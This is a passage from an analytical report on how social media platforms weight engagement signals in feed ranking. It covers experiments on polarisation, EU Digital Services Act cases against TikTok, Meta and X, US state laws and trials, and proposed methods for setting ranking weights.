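| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Position or number of hostile posts for a week | Small change in warmth towards opponents |

Switching ranking off had no detectable effect on attitudes in either the Facebook or the X experiment. The results appear to conflict only because the X experiment also tested switching ranking on, which did affect attitudes. The questions in the X experiment about the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine also concerned current news, where opinions are probably easier to change than party loyalty.

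Polarisation is harder to explain because two experiments on the same platform had different results. The extension removed nearly all hostile posts and left the rest of the feed largely unchanged. Switching to a chronological feed changes much more, including how many posts come from news organisations and entertainers, and some of these changes may cancel each other out. Duration may also matter, because participants in the extension study answered the final survey the day after the study ended, and a two-degree change could fade within weeks.

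The amount of politics in a feed also differs between platforms, and removing hostile posts can't do much for users who rarely see any. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports another Facebook experiment, in which researchers reduced posts from politically like-minded sources. Users then saw fewer uncivil posts as well, but did not become less polarised. The same researchers found that only a small proportion of what Facebook users see is explicitly about politics or news. In the extension study, which screened participants for political feeds, the share was 32%.

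The tweet-by-tweet ratings are consistent with this, because a tweet can briefly make a reader think worse of the other party without changing her answer to a survey weeks later.

### Which part of the ranking caused the difference

Outside comparisons of whole feeds, like a company's holdout experiments, measure the combined effect of every difference between the feeds. They rarely show which weight or cutoff caused that effect.

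For their 2023 audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues collected feeds between 11 and 27 February, the month of the reported boost to Musk's posts. Part of the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds could therefore come from that boost rather than from predicted engagement.

The causes of differences between X's ranked and chronological feeds are similarly unclear. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The weight given to likes could contribute to this gap, but so could popular posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which only the ranked feed includes. The chronological feed also shows new posts, which have had little time to collect likes. News organisations supplied 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the ranked feed, but the comparison doesn't show whether a weight, a filter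 or the choice of candidate posts caused the difference.

Epstein and colleagues come closest to blaming a particular weight. They suggest that Democrats reply angrily to posts that offend their values, and that X then shows them more such posts because it gives replies a high weight. In their data, users' likes and reposts fit their values fairly well, but their replies did not. Stanford HAI omits this distinction when it summarises the study as showing that users engage more with content they disagree with.

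The evidence for the reply explanation is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people and report that 6.8% of engagement events were replies. If that share refers to the same records, the explanation is based on about 65 replies. They cite a reply weight 27 times that of a like, but that figure comes from Twitter's 2023 formula and their feeds date from autumn 2024. X had not published newer weights by then, so the reply weight in use at the time is unknown. The researchers present the mechanism as a hypothesis that needs a causal test.

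Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported this conclusion in his response to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. He called the reply predictor the largest cause of ragebait (posts meant to provoke anger). He said that in July 2026 X gave the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that ragebait then fell by an order of magnitude.

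Bier's account makes the reply weight a more plausible cause, but he gave no data and didn't say how X measured ragebait. That same week, X also repaired the fault that may have filled feeds with strangers' posts, which could also have reduced ragebait. His description of the boost doesn't quite match the published code, which adds 15 to a reply weight of 5, making it four times as large.

### How to isolate one weight

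The most direct design is to randomise one weight and leave everything else unchanged. X could give randomly chosen users a reply weight of 2, 5 or 8 for two months, with the same candidates, prediction model and filters. The effect of changing weight *j* from *wⱼ* to *wⱼ′* on an outcome *Y*, such as anger or political attitudes, is then

$$
\Delta_j = E[Y \mid w_j', w_{-j}] - E[Y \mid w_j, w_{-j}]
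$$

where *w₋ⱼ* stands for all the other weights. To find out whether the reply weight matters more when the penalty for reports is low, X would have to randomise that penalty as well and compare the combinations.

X's 2025 code includes an option to vary weights randomly by user and day. If X used it and gave researchers the assigned weights along with users' survey answers, the researchers could estimate the effect of each weight separately. Daily variation would work for measuring immediate reactions, such as anger after reading. To measure effects on attitudes, X would need to keep each user's weights the same for weeks, because otherwise the effects of different weights would mix. Like any test that covers only some of a creator's audience, this design would still miss most of how creators respond.

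Such an experiment would also need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *δ* standard deviations between two equal groups, researchers need roughly

$$
n \approx \frac{16}{\delta^2}
$$

people in each. For the 0.12 that Gauthier and colleagues found when users switched ranking on, that is about 1,100. If one weight accounts for a fifth of the effect, *δ* is 0.024 and each group needs about 28,000. A platform can easily include that many users in an experiment, but academics who pay volunteers generally can't.

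An extension could provide a cheaper approximation. Researchers would train their own models to predict likes, replies and reports, then use those predictions to reorder the posts that X delivers, with a reply weight of 5 for one group and 2 for the other. Both groups must get reordered feeds, because if the control group kept X's original order, the comparison would also reflect every difference between the researchers' models and X's. The result would apply only to posts that X had already selected, and the researchers' less accurate predictions could make the weight look more or less important than it is on X.

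Outsiders can also study a change that the platform itself makes, if it affects only some posts. X's July 2026 bonus raised the reply weight only for posts by people who follow the user back. Suppose recorded feeds show 10% of the available posts by these mutual follows before the change and 16% afterwards, while the share for other followed accounts rises from 12% to 13%. The bonus probably caused five points of the six-point rise, since the other accounts rose by one point without it.

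Comparing two kinds of followed account reduces the influence of the fault that X fixed that week, because showing fewer posts by strangers would make room for both kinds. The comparison works only if both would otherwise have followed the same trend, which researchers can check against earlier months. Researchers would need recordings from before the change, so volunteers would have to be running the extension already when X announced it.

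## The dispute over engagement as a goal

On 5 October 2021 Frances Haugen testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the documents she had leaked. She said that ranking by engagement favours posts that provoke extreme reactions, and that on Instagram it could lead a teenager from healthy recipes to posts promoting anorexia. She wanted feeds in roughly chronological order, with some demotion of spam. She also asked Congress to change Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, so that companies would be liable for their ranking decisions. She argued that companies have full control over their algorithms but limited control over what people write.

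Mark Zuckerberg replied the same day that accusing Facebook of pushing angry content for profit was illogical, because advertisers don't want to appear next to it. But Haugen had not alleged bad intent, and had said in a television interview that Zuckerberg never set out to build a hateful platform. A formula that gives a comment thirty times the points of a like will promote arguments even if no one at the company wants them.

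Critics of engagement make several separate claims, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Whether engagement shows what people want

Ziv Epstein and other researchers argue that platforms mistake users' impulses for their preferences. A 2023 survey of Twitter users by Smitha Milli and colleagues supported this claim for political tweets but not for tweets overall. Engagement seems to be a tolerable guide to what people want on most subjects, but not on politics.

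Defenders of engagement reply that surveys have errors too. Suppose a user says she wants more long articles about foreign policy, then scrolls past every one. Her behaviour may show weak self-control, or her answer may describe the person she would like to be. If the company ranked her feed only by her survey answers, it would show her articles she doesn't read.

EU law requires TikTok to offer a feed that isn't personalised, and only 0.2% of its users choose it, according to a European Commission official quoted by the Armenian news site mitk.am in *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). This figure seems to favour the defenders, but it doesn't show what users think of engagement as a goal, because most people keep default settings and TikTok offers no feed that fits their tastes but ranks by something other than engagement. On X, where the alternative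 is a feed of accounts people chose to follow, 24% of the participants in the 2023 experiment were already using it.

### Whether it rewards divisive material

Haugen, several Facebook data scientists, and Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, have made this claim. The internal Facebook tests and the outside comparisons of feeds support it for both platforms, although they rarely show which weight is responsible. Nina Jankowicz, who studied social media in Central and Eastern Europe at the Wilson Center, told Hagey and Horwitz that the 2018 change made it harder for parties to reach supporters through their pages. This gave parties a reason to provoke comments and shares, often by appealing to anger.

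Traffic figures from the same period show that the formula did not simply favour divisive publishers. In the first half of 2018, the combative right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic compared with the previous six months, while ABC News lost 12%. Facebook was moving attention from publishers to friends, which could reduce Breitbart's overall traffic even if its angriest posts did better than its calmer ones. The figures also cover all traffic, not just visits from Facebook.

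Haugen's alternative, a chronological feed, also has drawbacks. When Andrew Guess and colleagues gave one to some Facebook and Instagram users in 2020, those users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although the amount of uncivil content fell on Facebook. Engagement ranking can therefore favour hostile content and still filter out some unreliable material.

### Whether it encourages compulsive use

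Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, has compared phone apps to slot machines since 2016. The European Commission now makes a related claim about TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, as do thousands of American plaintiffs in court.

A platform's logs can't easily confirm it. Suppose a user has the same chance *q* of stopping after each video. The expected number of videos she watches is then

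$$
E[N] = \frac{1}{q}
$$

If better ranking lowers a user's chance of stopping after each video from 5% to 4%, her average session grows from 20 videos to 25. She may be enjoying the videos more or finding it harder to stop, and the logs look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the company would have to ask her whether she had meant to stop earlier, or look for signs of trouble stopping, such as late-night use.

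The European Commission relies partly on signs of this kind. In July 2026 it said that Meta had disregarded information about how long minors use Instagram and Facebook at night, and that users could easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

Autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications also keep people on an app, which makes it harder to blame the ranking formula in particular. The Chinese experiment with bedtime reminders showed that a very small change in ranking can alter how much people use an app at night, but it didn't measure whether they wanted to stop. A platform could remove autoplay for one random group, change only the ranking weights for another, and compare the results.

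Officials sometimes overstate the scale of the problem. Eunews (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that five hours a day on social media amounts to 20 years of a child's life. Even if the habit lasted from birth to death, five hours a day would come to about 17 years over an 80-year life.

### Whether anyone answers for the numbers

Haugen told the Senate that Zuckerberg held more than 55% of Facebook's voting shares and that nobody else could hold him accountable. The 2020 dispute over downstream MSI illustrates her point, since Facebook could extend a safety measure to other subjects only if Zuckerberg found the loss of engagement acceptable. Voters and users had no part in that decision and didn't learn of it until the leak.

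This criticism would apply even if every weight were well chosen. But newspaper editors also choose what millions of people read without asking them, and most democracies consider that safer than letting officials choose. A government that could set the reply weight could reduce the reach of its critics. The argument for treating platforms differently is that readers can compare one newspaper's front page with another's, while each user sees a different feed and can't tell what the formula left out.

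### The case for ranking by engagement

Engagement data is abundant and arrives within seconds, and every proposed replacement is also a proxy. YouTube adopted watch time and Facebook adopted MSI as improvements on earlier measures, and critics later attacked both. Showing that engagement is flawed is therefore not enough, because the alternative might be worse. James Barnes, the former Facebook employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that there were "no easy silver bullets".

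Platforms also don't rank by engagement alone. YouTube combines its prediction of how long someone will watch a video with an estimate of how much they will value it. X subtracts points for predicted reports and mutes, and Facebook demotes posts that its classifiers flag. The protection these adjustments provide depends on their size, which outsiders know only for X.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep users satisfied, because people leave feeds that bore or upset them. Facebook rebuilt its feed in 2018 largely because it feared losing users. Such competition works best when people can tell what is bothering them and can switch platforms. It works less well for someone whose friends are all on one platform, and it gives a company little reason to prevent harm to people who don't use its platform.

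Some harms would exist under any ranking, because people seek out extreme channels, follow accounts that insult their opponents and share false stories with friends. Lars Backstrom of Facebook told Hagey and Horwitz that any algorithm risks promoting content that some users find objectionable or harmful. He is right, but platforms differ in how much of such content they promote, and a company can reduce the amount its own formula adds.

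In recent statements, the companies mostly defend their safety records and say little about engagement as a goal. In November 2026 a TikTok spokesperson said the platform gave users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. Meta said in October that it stood by its record and had been building safety tools for more than a decade, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

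### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most developed attempt to hold platforms accountable for their ranking. Article 27 requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommendation systems and the reasons for those parameters' relative importance, but it doesn't require them to disclose the numerical weights. A platform could probably comply by writing that replies count for more than likes because they take more effort, without revealing whether a reply counts twice or twenty times as much.

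Very large platforms have further duties, which the law professor Steve Peers summarises in a guide to the Act (Peers, 2026). Several of them bear on the formula:

| Duty | What it could reveal about the weights |
|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks, including risks from algorithms | Whether staff considered the side effects of a weight |
| Mitigate those risks | Whether the company changed a weight that caused harm |
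| Undergo independent audits | Whether the company's account matches its systems |
| Explain algorithms to regulators | The formula itself, in confidence |
| Give researchers access to data | Effects on what users see |
| Offer a feed not based on profiling | Nothing directly, but it provides a comparison |

The Act requires a risk assessment every year and before a platform introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It doesn't specify when a change to a weight is large enough to meet that test. Raising the weight of a reply from 5 points to 5.5 presumably isn't, but adopting something like MSI almost certainly would be.

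### The Commission's cases

The Commission enforces these duties against the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. It first issues preliminary findings, and the company can reply to them. The only fine in the table is against X. Except for November's, the TikTok entries follow the chronology in *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, a report by the Czech public broadcaster's ČT24.

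| Date | Platform | Subject | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | TikTok | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary findings |
| December 2025 | X | Blue checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | Fine of €120 million, under appeal |
| December 2025 | TikTok | Advertising transparency | Closed after TikTok made binding commitments |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings |
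| July 2026 | TikTok | Protection of minors | Preliminary findings |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary findings |
| November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the "For You" feed | Preliminary findings |

The EU fined X for breaching transparency duties, not for its ranking weights. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes a paid checkmark that misled users about who was behind an account and an advertising archive that researchers couldn't rely on. The Commission also found that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data, which matters for ranking only because it makes outside audits harder.

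X appealed in February 2026. It has also moved to comply, and the Commission accepted its plan in July, according to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*. In September the US Justice Department asked the EU's General Court for permission to support X's appeal, arguing that the Commission had exceeded its authority over American companies. The Trump administration calls the Act censorship, but none of the three breaches behind this fine concerned which opinions X allowed or promoted.

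The findings on addictive design come closer to addressing the ranking formula. In February, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, the Commission said that TikTok's endless supply of new videos could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July the Commission told Meta to make its recommendation system "less engagement-oriented", but didn't say in its announcement which actions should count for less or how to measure the result.

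### Viewing time and the "not interested" button

In November, the Commission objected more specifically that TikTok shows people who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image more and more of them. TikTok's algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences and disable viewing time as a signal. An official told mitk.am that this was the first case to address the engagement-based model directly.

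Viewing time can outweigh the "not interested" button even if nobody chose a low weight for the button. Suppose a user watches 70 weight-loss videos to the end in a week and presses "not interested" on one of them. The model then has 69 signs of interest and one of dislike. Even if a press counts as much as ten completed views, interest outweighs dislike by 69 to 10. A press would have to count as much as 69 completed views to balance them.

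Disabling viewing time would end this imbalance, but it would also remove the only signal that nearly every TikTok user provides. People actively engage with only a little over 5% of the videos TikTok recommends to them, so the system would have far less to learn from, and almost nothing from those who watch without reacting. The remaining signals would include comments and shares, which caused much of Facebook's trouble. A narrower remedy would keep viewing time but let the button override it for similar videos, though TikTok would then have to decide which videos count as similar.

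TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". It can still avoid a fine by offering changes that the Commission accepts, as it did over advertising.

### Whether the findings would survive in court

Julian Morgan, a legal commentator who supports action against compulsive design, doubts that the Commission's case against Meta is lawful. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), he argues that a public authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough that the company could have known what it required. The Act requires platforms to mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't define addictive design or mention autoplay, infinite scroll or engagement optimisation. The Commission can issue guidelines on such risks but had issued none on addictive design.

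The Commission can answer that the Act explicitly covers risks from algorithms and risks to mental well-being, and that a more detailed law would soon be out of date. This is a reasonable defence of the duty to assess risks, but a weaker defence of a particular remedy, because a company could hardly have worked out from those articles that it had to stop using viewing time.

The courts may not settle the question for years. The case against X took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a decision. At that pace, the Commission would decide on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027, on Meta's in December 2027 and on the "For You" feed in April 2028, and any appeals would follow. Morgan thinks the preliminary findings serve mainly as leverage in negotiations. In September, Regnier told reporters that the Commission had no satisfactory offer that would let it close the cases.

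### US state laws

American state laws on feeds have mostly concerned minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both passed in 2024, prohibit platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws define such a feed as one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions such as feeds of accounts the user has chosen to follow.

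These laws therefore regulate the use of personal information in ranking, not engagement itself. A feed that ranked posts by how likely a teenager was to call them worthwhile a week later would count as addictive, because it would use information about her. But a feed that showed everyone the country's most-commented posts would not, even if most of them were quarrels. Legislators avoided judging individual weights, but the laws treat better and worse personalised feeds alike.

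New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published draft rules in September 2025. That month, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand after a challenge by NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies. The court blocked a provision on displaying like counts and found it too early to rule on the requirement to establish users' ages, which begins in January 2027.

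A 2021 Texas law, HB 20, requires large platforms to publish information about how they use ranking algorithms. The Supreme Court sent the wider dispute over the law back to the lower courts in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The Court said that compiling a feed according to a platform's own content standards is expression protected by the First Amendment. It left open whether that protection covers a feed that responds only to how users behave.

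Hand-set weights make it difficult to decide whether a feed ranking is the company's own expression. A company could argue that weighting a reply at 5 and a like at 0.5 expresses a view about which conversations matter. A state could answer that the formula expresses nothing because it treats every reply alike, regardless of content. But the more a ranking is the company's own expression, the harder it is for the company to claim Section 230's protection for other people's posts.

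### The US trials

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Meta is appealing the jury's conclusion that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube has appealed too. The verdict concerned the design of the products as a whole, so it doesn't establish that ranking by engagement, rather than autoplay or notifications, harmed her.

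On 26 August Meta settled with nearly every US state over harm to teenagers and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, put the sum at $17.1 billion, while The Korea Times reports up to $18 billion. Meta will withhold $5.3 billion of the money unless TikTok and YouTube reach similar agreements with the states, according to Morris in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. Florida rejected the deal as too small.

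In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a larger penalty, $25 billion, which had little to do with ranking. The jury had concluded that the company deceived Facebook users about the privacy of their data and how it dealt with hate speech. Meta plans to appeal, according to The Korea Times.

Jury selection began in late October for a second Los Angeles trial, in which two teenagers blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive use. Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled with both teenagers, leaving Snap as the only defendant. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people. Lawyers on both sides treat the trial as a test for the roughly 9,800 similar cases still pending.

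## Choosing weights on better grounds

If the European Commission tells a company to be less "engagement-oriented", the company still has to choose new weights. Researchers and platforms have tried several methods, including calculating the weights and asking users about individual posts.

### A rule for weighing faithfulness against noise

Milli and colleagues present the most developed theory in *Choosing the Right Weights*. They judge each action by three properties. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely a user is to take the action on a post they would value on reflection than on one they wouldn't. Noise is the random error in the platform's prediction of the action. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for creators to provoke the action without making a better post.

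In their model, two creators compete for one user's attention, and one of them has the better post. The platform's prediction of action *j* on post *i* is

$$
\hat{y}_j(i) = v(i) + b_j(i) + e_j(i) + \xi_j(i)
$$

where *v* is the post's value to the user, *bⱼ* is her tendency to take the action for other reasons, *eⱼ* is the creator's effort to provoke it, and *ξⱼ* is random error with variance *σⱼ²*. If creators make no such effort, the value-faithfulness of the action, *Fⱼ*, is the average gap between the predictions for the better post and the worse one. The chance that the better post ranks first is

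$$
P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j F_j}{\sqrt{2\sum_j w_j^2 \sigma_j^2}}\right)
$$

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a larger ratio into a higher probability. The weights that make this chance as high as possible are

$$
w_j^* \propto \frac{F_j}{\sigma_j^2}
$$

Suppose one action has a faithfulness of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1, and another has a faithfulness of 0.8 and a variance of 0.4. The rule gives 0.5/0.1 = 5 and 0.8/0.4 = 2. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.71 and 0.29, so the more faithful action gets the smaller weight. Other choices do worse:

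| How the platform sets the weights | First action | Second action | Better post ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness divided by variance | 0.71 | 0.29 | 92.4% |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 90.3% |
| Faithfulness alone | 0.38 | 0.62 | 88.2% |
| Only the more faithful action | 0 | 1 | 81.4% |

Rare actions are hard to predict, but they sometimes deserve large weights. Suppose a user likes 10% of the posts she values and 4% of the others, and the model's typical error is 2 percentage points. She copies the link of 0.10% of the posts she values and 0.02% of the others, with a typical error of 0.05 points. The rule gives 0.06/0.02² = 150 for a like and 0.0008/0.0005² = 3,200 for a copied link, so the link should weigh about 21 times as much. X gives a copied link forty times the weight of a like, and a rule of this kind could produce a similar ratio.

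*DrEM* (2026) provides some evidence from a live short-video platform that accounting for prediction error changes the ranking. In a seven-day A/B test, a ranking system that did this raised follows by 1.2% and comments by 1.4%, but video views by only 0.7%. The paper attributes the difference to noisier predictions for rare actions, which more often put two videos in the wrong order. These gains in engagement don't show that users valued the videos more.

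### When creators respond

In the model, each creator can spend effort on provoking an action, and the cost rises with the square of the effort. At equilibrium, when neither creator can gain by changing course, both make the same effort:

$$
e_j^* = f\,\frac{w_j}{A_j}
$$

Here *Aⱼ* measures how hard it is to manipulate action *j*, and *f* measures how much a small gain in score improves a creator's chance of ranking first. Creators put more effort into actions that have a high weight or are easy to provoke.

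For the user, the two efforts cancel out. If both creators end their posts with a provocative question that raises the predicted chance of a reply by two percentage points, both scores rise by 0.10 at X's August reply weight of 5, and the order stays the same. The best weights for users are therefore the same as without manipulation. The creators are worse off because both spent effort and neither moved up. For their sake, a platform should give more weight to actions that are hard to manipulate.

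Creators waste the most effort when predictions are moderately noisy. With very noisy predictions, the ranking is nearly random and effort is hardly worthwhile, while a small increase in score rarely changes who wins if predictions are very accurate.

The result for users depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that both creators find it equally hard to raise engagement. A political party with a social media team can provoke replies more easily than someone posting about her street, and if only the party does so, its post can overtake a better one. The second is that this effort doesn't change the post's value. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that Facebook's formula pushed his staff to make worse posts, which this model can't represent. Milli and colleagues note that effort can also improve a post, and say their result wouldn't hold in that case either.

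The formula also becomes less reliable when people react in different ways to posts they value, for example by saving good recipes but sharing good jokes. In simulations with many posts, it came close to the best weights only when users reacted the same way to every post they valued.

### The test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tested the rule on a dataset of about 70 million links shared publicly on Facebook. The dataset lists each link's views and reactions by age, gender and political leaning, with random noise added to protect privacy. They used the 2017 data and kept only links with at least 100,000 views in a month, which accounted for 90% of views.

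They chose the "love" reaction as their measure of value. An action's faithfulness was its correlation with love, so love itself scored 1. They estimated noise by recalculating reaction rates on repeated random samples of the data. They used each month's figures to set the weights for ranking the next month's links.

The paper compares three sets of weights. The first followed the rule and gave the most weight to love and wow. The second used faithfulness alone and favoured love and like. The third was Facebook's own, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes. The weights that followed the rule produced the most user value, the least misinformation and the highest-quality sources. The paper gives the size of these differences only in a chart.

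The result for user value is partly circular. The researchers calculated a link's value by adding up its reactions, each multiplied by its correlation with love, and then tested weights derived from the same kind of correlation, so those weights would be expected to beat Facebook's. The comparison with weights based on faithfulness alone is more informative. Both sets of weights used the same correlations, so the advantage must come from allowing for noise.

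The results for misinformation and source quality are stronger evidence because they come from fact-checkers and expert ratings that weren't used to set the weights. But no user saw the new ranking. The researchers reordered links that had already become popular under Facebook's formula, and they used reaction rates from the month they were ranking. A live system would have to predict those rates.

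The love reaction is also a doubtful measure of value. People may love a false story about a miracle cure, and few would choose a heart for a careful report on a famine. Milli and colleagues use the reaction as an illustration and suggest that platforms measure value with surveys instead. If users liked 12% of the posts they said they valued in a survey and 4% of the rest, the faithfulness of a like would be the difference, 0.08.

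### Inferring value from one action

An earlier method, from Milli, Belli and Hardt's *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020), needs no survey. It treats value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation and infers it from what users do. The method requires an anchor, an action whose meaning the researchers are sure of. For Twitter's notifications about recommended tweets, they chose the "See less often" button, assuming that nobody who pressed it valued the notification. They rejected the like button because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

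They then drew a diagram of which actions depend on which others. A user can't reply to a tweet, for example, before opening it. With three days of data, the method estimated how likely a user was to have valued a notification, given each action:

| Action | Estimate | Estimate with one connection missing |
|---|---|---|
| Click the notification inside the app | 65% | 32% |
| Open it from the phone's home screen | 69% | 44% |
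| Watch a video | 77% | 25% |
| Click a link | 84% | 32% |
| Reply | 93% | 57% |
| Stay more than 12 seconds | 95% | 25% |

The last column comes from a version of the diagram that didn't account for people often opening a notification before pressing "See less often". Since the researchers started from an assumed 50% chance of value, that version implied that watching a video was a sign of dislike. They corrected the mistake, but it shows how much the estimates depend on a diagram drawn by hand.

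The method can also learn from combinations of actions. When a user spent a long time in the app after opening a notification, the estimate was 91% if she opened it from the home screen and 64% if she was already in the app. A weighted sum would add the same amount for the long session in both cases.

To estimate how valued and unwanted notifications differ, the researchers also assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. They judged the results by whether the order of the actions looked sensible, and left a comparison with survey answers for later work. That comparison would help check the 93% figure for replies, because the method treats someone who replies in anger and never touches the button as a satisfied user.

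### Asking users about posts

Surveys measure value more directly. The platform asks users about a random sample of posts, trains a model to predict their answers, and adds the prediction to the ranking formula as another term. At the 2023 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, five of the seven platforms said they already used such questions. Random sampling avoids a bias in engagement data, where a small minority of users often supplies most of the actions.

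The predictions are weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Weak predictions can still help across many posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?", and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

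Survey answers also depend on the wording. Participants had found that people answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Most people choose four or five on five-point scales, so YouTube offered several grades of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding".

Facebook asks some viewers of its short videos "How well does this video match your interests?", with answers from one to five (PPC Land, *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, 2026). It gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted answer and demotes those with a low one. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that more users kept coming back. According to Lakhani's *Meta’s New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement* (2026), the precision of Meta's predictions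 of interest is 63.2%, up from 48.3% with the earlier signals, though this doesn't show how much the feed improved.

Asking users how well a video matches their interests is a limited way to measure its value. A teenager with an eating disorder could truthfully answer that diet videos match her interests very well. Meta's model would then promote more of them, which is close to what the Commission objects to on TikTok.

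Trials elsewhere have had encouraging results, but their measures of success favour engagement. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that, in a seven-day test on a short-video platform, aligning the ranking with questionnaire answers raised reported satisfaction, reduced reported dissatisfaction and increased viewing time. The paper presents the extra viewing as a sign of "sustained user value", but a week is too short to show that the value lasts.

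*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) improved on that system in another seven-day test by correcting for bias in the satisfaction data. The paper lists retention, viewing time, likes and comments as its measures of user satisfaction, all of which track behavior rather than users' own reports of how satisfied they are.

### Quality scores and slow gains

A quality score rates a post regardless of who sees it, for example as clickbait, spam or authoritative news. Paid raters, or a classifier trained on their ratings, may assign the scores. Workshop participants generally believed that many such scores help keep users in the long run, although posts with high scores often get less engagement.

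Two cases from Cunningham and colleagues show how slowly the benefit can appear. YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a holdout group. Facebook instead removed many quality terms for a random group of users. These users saw about 0.4% more posts than others after a month but were less active after two years. An ordinary two-week test would have favoured the wrong choice in both cases.

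Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, told Hendrix why this knowledge has had limited effect (*Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, 2024). It is hard to convince someone that a change that hurts this quarter's figures will pay off in two years, especially when nobody can be sure it will.

The Facebook case mostly concerns clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements, which few people would defend. It is less informative about political posts, where people disagree about what quality is and a company's definition could favour one side.

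Ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, so it is hard for a platform to choose weights by whether they make people happier overall instead of defining quality. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between users with the Meaningful Social Interactions ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. To detect an effect of 0.01 standard deviations reliably, a company would need about 160,000 answers from each group, and a new set of answers for every weight it wanted to test.

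### Rewarding approval from opposed groups

Some platforms reward posts that appeal to people who usually disagree, an approach known as bridging-based ranking. In a simple version, the platform multiplies the approval rates of two groups:

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a politician | 95% | 25% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Report on a hospital | 58% | 55% | 56.5% | 0.32 |

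Ranking by the average puts the attack first, while ranking by the product puts the hospital report first. The figures are invented, but X's Community Notes works on a similar principle. Users write notes correcting misleading posts, and the system identifies the division that most separates raters and favours notes that both sides support. Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that readers rated such notes more helpful and that the notes did better at correcting false information.

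An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher in quality, with less bullying and more respectful language. In 2022, Facebook also used disapproval from varied groups to identify accounts that post low-quality content, which improved users' ratings of quality by more than 2%.

This evidence is better for notes and comments than for whole feeds. Readers of a note want to know whether a claim is true, but people also use a feed to follow a cause or talk to others like them. A post about discrimination against a small minority might get little approval from anyone else, and a true report that embarrasses one party will divide readers. Platforms that rewarded only agreement would probably show fewer posts of both kinds. Campaigners could also pose as members of the other side to make support look broader than it is.

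### Letting software search for the weights

*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that picks new weights each time a user loads the home feed. A full set of weights has far too many combinations to test, so Pinterest automated only two, one for saving a post and one for seeing related posts. Each can take seven values, which gives 49 combinations.

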